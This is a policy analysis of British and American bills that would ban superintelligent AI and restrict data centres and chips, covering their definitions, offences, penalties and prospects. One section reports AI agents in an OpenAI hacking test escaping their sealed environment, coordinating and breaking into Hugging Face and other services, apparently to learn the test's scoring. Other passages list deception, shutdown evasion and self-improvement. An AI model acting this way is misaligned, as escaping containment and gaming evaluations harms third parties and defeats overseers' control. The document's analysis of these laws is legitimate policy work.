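Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban AI systems for reaching a dangerous level of capability, which no law in force does. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to the House of Commons the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law.

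ControlAI's draft of May 2026 has 42 clauses. The September text's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and by Mondaq, differs from the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". This should have no legal effect, since the plural in a British statute normally includes the singular. Neither article reproduces the clauses on offences and powers, so the May draft remains the fullest source for them, though some details may have changed since.

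### Power over the state as the test

Under clause 3 of ControlAI's draft, a superintelligence must be able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert "relevant human authorities" (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) and seriously damage national security as a result. The draft defines an AI system as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which includes nearly everything built with machine learning.

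The definition does not mention intelligence. It would allow a system that outperformed every living scientist if the police and the army could still stop it, but it might ban a much narrower program that could disable police and military networks. It also covers a system that does such damage only on a person's orders. Sobel's earlier proposal for an AI "kill switch" applied only to systems able to compromise national security autonomously and to escape human oversight.

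A common objection to defining a system by its effects is that nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army. The draft partly avoids this problem by also regulating three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence, so prosecutors can act before a superintelligence exists.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

The Home Secretary would have to designate compute as a precursor resource, which is a measurable input. The draft defines compute as the capacity of chips designed or configured mainly for AI work. Large providers, such as data centre companies, would have to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any provider that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it. The draft has no compute threshold and does not limit how much compute a customer may buy.

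Precursor skills are capabilities of an AI system that suggest it is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

Under the bill, a system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with people playing a nominal part or only carrying out the system's directions. An agent that breaks into a network on its own would qualify, but a chatbot that answers a hacker's questions would not. Persuading someone to express a political opinion would not count as manipulation.

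The third skill could cover ordinary business software. A bank's trading system that invests without human direction arguably already has this skill, and the bank pays people to improve it. The bank could reply that a capability counts only if greater proficiency is reasonably regarded as a sign of approaching superintelligence. The Home Secretary could also describe the skill more narrowly in regulations.

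Clause 13 would require the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against material improvements in these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and manage other abilities that could carry over into them. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a statement of the threats the rules address and the evidence that the rules are adequate but not excessive. The Home Secretary would have to review that statement at least every six months.

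Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research, and clause 14 bans it outright.

The rules on all three precursors depend on regulations that the Home Secretary must make, but the draft sets no deadline. A reluctant government could leave much of the Act without effect for months or years, although a court might eventually order it to make the regulations.

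### Offences and penalties

| Clause | Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Work designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development | Intent | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| 7(1)(b) | Work that risks doing either | Reckless disregard | As above |
| 9 | Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intent | As above |
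| 13 | Failing to take the prescribed precautions | No intent needed; "reasonable excuse" is a defence | Fine set by regulations |
| 14 | Automated AI research | Intent | As for clause 7 |
| 19 | Giving false information or destroying records | Intent to conceal | Two years in prison |
| 30 | Disobeying an inspector, notice or direction | No intent needed; "reasonable excuse" is a defence | Two years in prison |

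The offence of intentional development can cover developers who are not trying to build superintelligence, because work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. A security company that trained an agent to break into its clients' networks with their permission might therefore commit the offence, depending on whether a court regarded access that the client had allowed as "unauthorised". Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a defence to this charge.

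The main prohibitions also bind the Crown and, unlike the European and South Korean laws, have no exemption for defence or national security. Britain's intelligence services could not train an AI agent to autonomously break into a hostile state's networks. Ministers in any government would probably demand an exemption before supporting the bill.

Clause 9 is narrower because it covers only intentional deployment or operation. Courts usually require proof of knowledge for a crime this serious, so an operator who did not realise what the system could do would have a good defence. The draft does not criminalise recklessly running a superintelligence that someone else developed.

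A company with a turnover of £36.5 billion could be fined £3.65 billion, or 10 per cent of its turnover, for one of the most serious offences. The maximum under the EU's rules for the most capable models is 3 per cent. For each day the offence continued, the court could add up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover, which in this example is £5 million. The court would also have to order the forfeiture and destruction of the model weights, training data, code and hardware involved, unless investigators needed them as evidence. The draft makes no exception for chips the offender had rented, so a cloud provider could lose equipment because of a customer's crime.

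Under clause 22, anyone partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty of it. An engineer would escape conviction by proving that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary would have to set up protection for whistleblowers within six months of the Act's passing. The Act would come into force three months after it passed, so employees could face prosecution before that protection existed.

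The May draft also has cross-referencing errors. For example, clause 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that provision concerns the Home Secretary's reviews, and the offence is in section 13(9). Judges can correct an obvious slip, but a defendant could dispute the correction. MPs could easily fix these errors in committee.

### A coding model that becomes better at hacking

Suppose a company in Cambridge trains a general coding model on chips in Britain. Its previous model could break into 2 of 20 practice networks without human help, and the new one can break into 9. Nobody at the company set out to improve this ability.

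A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent, because the company designed the training to improve coding. If the training had included exercises in breaking into networks, the case would be much easier to prove. The company could not defend itself by arguing that the exercises were a minor part of research with another purpose.

The prosecutor would more likely allege recklessness, which has two parts. The first is that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Under clause 8(2), the court must presume this risk if the work resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill. Clause 13 defines an improvement as material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in capacity. That definition formally applies only within clause 13, but a court would probably also use it for clause 8(2). A rise from 2 networks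 to 9 would very likely satisfy it.

The prosecutor would therefore not have to show that the model was close to superintelligence. The draft does not specify whether the company could rebut the presumption. A British court would probably allow it to try, given the presumption of innocence and the possible life sentence. The company might, for instance, show that its model was still far worse at hacking than models already on sale.

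The company must also have failed to give the risk due consideration, or have gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped. Clause 8(2) does not help the prosecutor prove this, but clause 8(3) might. If the company had failed to take the prescribed precautions, for example by leaving attack code in its training data, and that failure was materially connected with the risk, the court would treat the company as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

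If the company had followed the regulations, the court would consider whether the risk was foreseeable, whether the company had ignored test results, and what other precautions it had taken. But under clause 8(4), a precaution does not count in the company's favour to the extent that it was designed to manage the risks from superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. Filters that refuse hacking requests, checks on customers and protection of the weights against theft would probably count for little, because they leave the model's abilities intact. Extra filtering of the training data, or a rule to stop training when hacking scores rose, would count.

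The British bill departs sharply from current practice. Many of the commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks are to put safeguards around a capable model. Under the bill, those safeguards would mainly help an offender at sentencing, when the court must consider any steps they took to limit or mitigate the risk.

If the company trained the model further after seeing the test result, the prosecutor could present the result as a warning that the company had ignored. If it stopped and told the Home Office, it could rely on a self-reporting scheme for accidental results, provided it could show that it had taken the prescribed measures. Without the scheme, a company that feared prosecution might avoid testing its models for hacking at all.

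It might be impossible to train a much better coding model without also making it better at hacking, because repairing a software flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. If regulators found no way to separate the two abilities, the bill could stop most progress on general coding models in Britain.

Defenders use these abilities too. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tools had recently helped find a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. British defenders could still buy such tools from abroad, since the draft does not ban using models that fall short of superintelligence. The draft would mainly burden companies that develop models in Britain.

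### AI agents that run experiments with approval

Suppose a laboratory in London uses AI agents to study new training methods. Every evening the agents propose 30 experiments. A researcher reads the proposals, rejects some and approves the rest. The agents then write the code, run the experiments overnight and report the results.

Clause 6 defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

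The London agents meet the first condition because they propose the experiments, but not the second, because the researcher approves each design before it runs. The laboratory therefore does not break clause 14, though it would still have to take the precautions against hacking and the other precursor skills.

Suppose that one method works well, and the agents redesign it and start another round while the researcher is asleep. The agents acted with material autonomy if the redesign is a new material stage, because nobody approved it, but not if it is only a detail of the approved experiment. The draft does not define a material stage, even though people at the laboratory could face life imprisonment if they get this wrong. A careful laboratory would set limits in advance on what the agents could change and have them stop there.

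The draft is also vague about how careful the approval must be. Under clause 5, a person's involvement does not count if it is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no such wording. A researcher who approved 300 proposals in ten minutes might therefore keep the laboratory within the law. A court could decide that this was not real approval, but the laboratory's lawyers would point out that the drafters excluded perfunctory involvement in clause 5 but not in clause 6. Parliament could close the gap by repeating the words in clause 6.

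The ban applies to the objective of enabling AI systems to do research autonomously. A project to build agents that could later work without a researcher might therefore break it from the start, even if a researcher approved every experiment.

### Inspections, notices and emergency directions

Clause 25 allows "challenge inspections", a term from arms control for inspections made at short notice because of a suspicion. Under the bill, however, the Home Secretary could send inspectors to a regulated chip provider, or to a developer with monitoring obligations under clause 13, without suspecting either of an offence. Inspectors could enter business premises without a judge's warrant, copy records and test any AI system they found. They could also forbid the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder for developers to train later models to pass them.

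The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to someone who had probably broken the law, or was likely to, if the activity risked contributing to superintelligence. The notice could require them to stop the activity or switch off equipment, and the draft sets no limit on how long it could last. A preservation notice would forbid a company from deleting or altering possible evidence, and clause 28 would require companies to help the authorities use these powers.

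Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if they reasonably believed that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if no one had broken the law. The direction could stop a training run for up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after reviewing the case and giving Parliament reasons. Unlike officials under the American AI Kill Switch Act, the Home Secretary could therefore act on a worrying test result alone.

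The draft provides no appeal against a suspension notice or an emergency direction. A company would have to seek judicial review, in which the court examines whether the minister acted lawfully and does not normally decide whether the danger was real.

### Acts in Britain and a treaty for everyone else

Under clause 38, an offence requires activities in the United Kingdom, but it is enough if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could therefore break the law by designing a model there and training it on chips in America. A director in California who approved a project in Cambridge could also be guilty. A company that did all its work in California would not be guilty, even if its model endangered Britain.

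A developer could respond by moving its researchers abroad. The bill's supporters therefore present the ban as a first step towards an international one. Clause 32 would oblige the government to seek a treaty that bans superintelligence worldwide, restricts its precursors and provides for inspections. The treaty should also let its members adopt measures to induce other countries to join.

Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international meeting every six months and report to Parliament every year. Within six months, they would also need plans for the appearance of a superintelligence in Britain or abroad, including how the army, police and intelligence services would respond. The British ban would not depend on the negotiations, so it would continue even if no other country agreed to one.

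### The government's refusal

Sobel had already tried to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported his proposal to let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords.

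The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson argued that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The government also said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and promised a "science-led approach" through its AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models.

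The argument about other countries is correct, but it does not defeat the case for Sobel's amendment. If a dangerous system were running in a British data centre, an order to shut the building down might stop or at least slow it. The argument is stronger against the superintelligence bill, which could not restrict work done wholly abroad, though the bill's duty to seek a treaty partly addresses this problem.

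The government has given little explanation for refusing to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were still considering narrower measures on national security risks. In December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

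The letter asking Andy Burnham to support the bill was also dated 11 September. According to Stan, its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a wider coalition for binding rules on the most powerful AI, which is a substantial number for a new cause, though the Commons alone has 650 members.

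In October the government proposed a narrower measure of its own, an amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the date as 19 October and the purpose as understanding AI-related incidents and preventing their repetition. According to Smith, who opposes the amendment, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model.

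Smith worries that such powers would delay British access to foreign models. She cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain has no general AI law, so the British delays must have other causes.

Burnham went further in describing the danger before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He warned that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Clause 14 would ban research into this kind of self-improvement. Instead of a ban, Burnham proposed four international "guardrails": human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He hopes countries will agree on them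 as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. The government has therefore moved closer to the bill's supporters on the need for an international agreement, but it still proposes no ban at home.

The bill has made little progress. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. It said the bill would probably not get much further. The Commons considers private members' bills on a limited number of Fridays, and a single MP can block a bill by objecting when there is no time to debate it.

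By early December, no source had reported that the bill had passed its second reading. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on 13 November. The planned debate, led by an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, could put pressure on ministers but could not change the law. Sobel's bill will lapse if Parliament does not pass it by the end of the session.

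## The American bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Unlike the British bill, it would therefore stop work on nearly every new frontier model, including models that nobody suspects of approaching superintelligence. It would also permanently prohibit superintelligence and any system with certain dangerous capabilities.

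Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They published only a summary that day and introduced the bill three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the summary did.

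### The break-in at Hugging Face

The sponsors' main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 agents got online, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

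The sponsors complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The attack began on 11 July and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, so the delay was nine days unless the sponsors are counting from an earlier stage of the escape. They also quote some of the agents' messages, such as "We should obey collective", which make the agents sound like conspirators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test's scoring worked. This explanation is less dramatic, but it supports the case for a restriction at least as well, because it means that agents broke into a real company as a by-product of a routine test.

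Anthropic and Meta had similar, smaller incidents. The sponsors point out that all three companies once pledged to stop development if they could not keep it safe, and present the bill as a way to hold them to those pledges. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge in February.

### The definition of superintelligence

The bill has two tests for superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. The first is about how well the system performs compared with people, and the second is about what it could do to them. Both tests changed between the summary and the bill.

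| | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September, as the sponsors and press describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Level of performance | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Most domains or tasks |
| Systems that fall just short | Covered if someone could easily modify them to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Danger | Able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

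The left column follows Sanders and Casar. The right column combines their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, with the account of the bill's text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

Suppose a system does better than people in 6 of 20 fields, equally well in 10 and worse in 4. It matches or exceeds human performance in 16 fields, which is surely a broad range, so it would have been banned under the definition in the summary. It exceeds human performance in only 6, so the first test in the introduced bill would not cover it.

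The change therefore removes human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence, from the main prohibition. Several of the leading companies say they are trying to build it. Under the summary they would have had to abandon that goal, but under the bill they could pursue it after the pause if the new department approved and the system had none of the forbidden capabilities.

Dropping the words about easy modification may matter as much. A developer could stop one small round of training short of a system that meets the definition. Under the summary, that system would already have been illegal. If the bill has no equivalent wording, prosecutors would have to wait until someone completed the training, or rely on another part of the bill. The sponsors also haven't specified which people a system must outperform. Exceeding the average adult in most fields is a far lower bar than exceeding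 the best specialist in each.

### The dangerous capabilities

The permanent ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Uplift normally means making someone more capable than they would be without the AI system. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves. Casar stressed recursive self-improvement when he presented the bill to reporters, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

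This part of the bill could prohibit some existing models, though Tom's Guide correctly says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July, so they had the capacity for one. Nearly any chatbot can deceive a person, for instance when a user asks it to bluff in a game, so the department or a court would have to read "deceive" more narrowly, perhaps as misleading the people who operate the system about what it is doing.

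The British bill avoids some of these problems by counting a skill only if the system can use it independently. The American ban on uplift would also cover a system that only helps a human weapons designer. The American approach fits the danger better, because a terrorist with a good assistant is dangerous even if the assistant can do nothing alone. But it would also cover models that are useful to chemists and virologists for the same reason they are useful to weapons designers.

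It is less clear what a developer would have to do after finding such a capability. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that the department would monitor, whereas Casar and HK01 say it would be banned. Developers would have to destroy only superintelligence itself. The department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that developers could keep other models by retraining them.

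HK01 reports that the bill would ban developing, deploying, possessing or funding superintelligent systems. The funding ban could be powerful, since frontier developers depend on outside investors. It might also stop an American fund from paying for a superintelligence project abroad, because the payment would be made in the United States.

### What the pause would stop

The threshold for the pause counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to The Standard. Training usually uses floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part, but chips can also do some of the work in whole numbers. Counting both prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by switching formats. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

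The threshold is a tenth of California's, and many companies can afford to reach it. Reaching it would take 10,000 chips about a month, or about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $14 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from 12 developers, not all of them American. Developers announced about two a month during 2024, a pace that would take the total past 60 by late 2026. The pause would therefore affect all the leading companies and their recent products, but not the thousands of smaller models that businesses and universities use.

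The pause would forbid training, modifying and fine-tuning covered systems, as well as deploying any that were not yet released. A company could keep selling a model that was already on the market but could not change it. This could make some products less safe. If a company discovered that its model gave usable instructions for making a poison, it could filter the answers with separate software or withdraw the model, but a strict ban on modification would stop it from retraining the model to refuse. The final law should make an exception for such repairs.

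The ban on fine-tuning would also restrict people who have never trained a large model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, and its weights have been available to download since 2024. An American graduate student who adapted it to summarise court records would be modifying a covered system, though officials would rarely find out.

The pause would not affect most specialised scientific AI. Training ESM3, a large protein-design model, took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Casar told reporters, fairly, that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". Researchers who rely on general models would still have to wait for better ones.

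The pause might also not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face if the pause had begun after OpenAI trained the models. The Standard does not include testing in its list of acts, and a court might not regard a test as deployment. Prosecutors would have a stronger case under the ban on systems capable of unauthorised cyberattacks.

### How the pause would end

The pause would begin immediately, but when it ends would depend partly on the new Department of Artificial Intelligence being "fully staffed". Large agencies almost always have vacancies, so the department or a court would have to decide what "fully staffed" means. The Senate can also leave the top job empty. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republicans wanted to change the agency first. Opponents of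 AI could use the same tactic to prolong the pause.

The president, who would nominate the secretary, would have a different incentive. If he wanted development to resume, he could quickly fill the department with people who shared his view and have them issue weak rules. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He also ordered his administration to call all AI "super intelligence", although this would not affect the bill, which has its own definition. The bill ties the end of the pause to the existence of rules, and an advisory board of experts could recommend strict rules but not require them.

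After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

The requirement for approval before public release would not cover a model that a company used only for its own research. The department could still watch such a model, because it would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". A company that depended on its charter would have good reason to cooperate.

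### Penalties and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Tom's Guide reports that the 20-year maximum prison sentence applies to certain company decision-makers, and to people who do not belong to a company, if they violate the law recklessly. Employees who do not make such decisions would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to HK01. The bill would treat an ordinary engineer much more leniently than the British draft, under which anyone partly responsible for a company's offence could face life imprisonment.

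A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and other assets involved in the violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. This threat is credible for a specialist developer such as Anthropic. It is less credible for Alphabet, Google's parent company, because prosecutors would probably ask for forfeiture rather than close a search engine, an email service and a phone business that billions of people use.

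The sponsors describe the bill's maximum prison sentence as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but it is lower than the minimum for the most obvious nuclear offence. Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without government authority. Under section 222, the sentence is 25 years to life, with a fine of up to $2 million. The sponsors may have been thinking of another federal crime, helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons programme, which carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

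Congress set the 25-year minimum in 2004. Before then, the maximum was ten years, unless the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

To convict someone of the nuclear offence, a prosecutor must also prove knowledge, whereas recklessness would be enough under the bill. Unlike someone building an atomic bomb, a developer could train a system that passed the legal limit without being sure that it had. Requiring knowledge would give companies a reason not to test their models. It is reasonable to punish recklessness, though less severely than deliberately building a bomb.

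### Constitutional objections

AI companies would almost certainly challenge the Act in court, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech and that the government's licensing rules for exporting it were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court in New York accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The companies' argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, because programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions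 of numbers. A ban that also stopped people from publishing research papers would be far more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

The objection that the law is too vague is more serious. Due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges had to guess how much risk a crime usually involved. A developer facing 20 years in prison could argue that nobody can know in advance which system "exceeds human cognitive performance" in most domains. The government could answer that only reckless people would go to prison, and courts do treat such a requirement as reducing vagueness. But the requirement does not help much if it is unclear which systems the law covers. The department could improve the law's chances by publishing specific tests. The pause does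 not have this weakness because it uses a numerical threshold.

Companies might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that a state did not have to compensate a brewery owner whose property became nearly worthless under its alcohol ban, because the state was preventing a harm and had not taken the building for itself. This precedent would probably protect the pause. If the government seized weights that a company had trained lawfully before the Act passed, the company would have a stronger claim, especially if officials kept the weights instead of destroying them.

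The secretary's power to change the threshold raises the question of how far Congress can let an official decide what counts as a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the attorney general to add drugs temporarily to the list of banned substances, because Congress had limited that power with specific criteria. Courts would probably uphold the secretary's power if the Act set similar limits.

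### Supporters and prospects

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should be taking such a gamble. A Google DeepMind software engineer, Swante Scholz, who was speaking only for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

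Not everyone who campaigns for restrictions fully supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. ITIF (2026) called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice American competitiveness.

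The bill would also direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek an international agreement. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty required both countries to destroy missiles, and neither had to disarm first. The bill, by contrast, would stop American developers before any agreement existed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause under those conditions.

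In early December both versions were still in committee, the Senate bill in the Commerce Committee and the House bill in the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, which they did on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the House bill's original backers, wrote that a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1", which means January 2027.

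Ansari sits on two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, but leads neither. If the House bill goes to the same committee after its sponsors reintroduce it, she could press for a hearing. The sponsors might then have to explain which people a superintelligence must outperform and whether companies may repair their models during the pause. To become law, the bill would still have to overcome a Senate filibuster and Trump's veto.

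## Laws that restrict data centres and chips

A government can restrict frontier AI by limiting the data centres and chips that developers need, without defining what counts as a dangerous system. However, a developer that already has enough chips can continue developing frontier AI.

### The federal moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, six months before his bill to ban superintelligence. Under the U.S. Senate text, a site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. Most ordinary racks draw less than 10 kilowatts, so the sites that meet this test are mainly AI sites,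 along with some scientific supercomputers. Neighbouring sites under common control count as one, so a company cannot avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into small buildings.

A 20-megawatt data centre can still do a lot of computing. The kind of chip AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the site could run about 14,000 of them and perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks. A company that built just below the limit would risk a court deciding that such work was "at scale".

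Once the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade an existing one. The bill does not define an upgrade. If the term includes replacing old chips with new ones, American computing power for AI would stop growing almost at once; otherwise, companies could keep adding capacity to the buildings they have. In both cases, a developer could keep training models of any size in its existing data centres.

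The moratorium would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions:

- The federal government must approve AI products before their release.
- Workers must share in the gains from AI, and policies must prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies.
- New data centres must provide union jobs, and local communities must be able to reject them.

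One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so that a company could not argue in court that Congress had already met the conditions. But a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, and the list would matter only as a political argument. Most of the conditions have little to do with dangerous AI.

Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, among other things. The list does not include how many chips a site holds, who rents them or what models are trained there. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. An inspector could presumably count chips to check whether an owner had upgraded a site, but the department would not have to collect that information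 routinely. The bill sets no fines or prison terms, so the government would probably have to ask a court to stop unlawful construction.

### The export clause

A moratorium in the United States alone would encourage companies to build abroad. To prevent this, Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, and of equipment that contains them, to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The ban would apply to hardware that the buyer wanted for an AI data centre or for training or running AI at scale. It would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers to a new user within a country. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors present the clause as a way to stop a global race. *Section by Section*, their summary of the bill, says it would promote international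 coordination on AI safety.

To get American chips for a new data centre, Malaysia, for example, would first have to require approval of AI products before release and adopt comparable rules on jobs, electricity and local consent. Each country could decide for itself whether to adopt such laws in exchange for chips, without signing a treaty or waiting for its neighbours.

No country has such a set of laws today. The European Union does not require approval before release, and China's filing system does not give communities a veto over data centres. The United States would not have these laws either when the clause took effect. Unless the Secretary interpreted "comparable" very loosely, the clause would begin as an embargo on almost every country, including Britain and Japan. It has no end date, so it would continue after Congress lifted the moratorium at home. The pressure on countries that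 had not adopted such laws would be greatest then, because they would still go without chips while American companies could build again.

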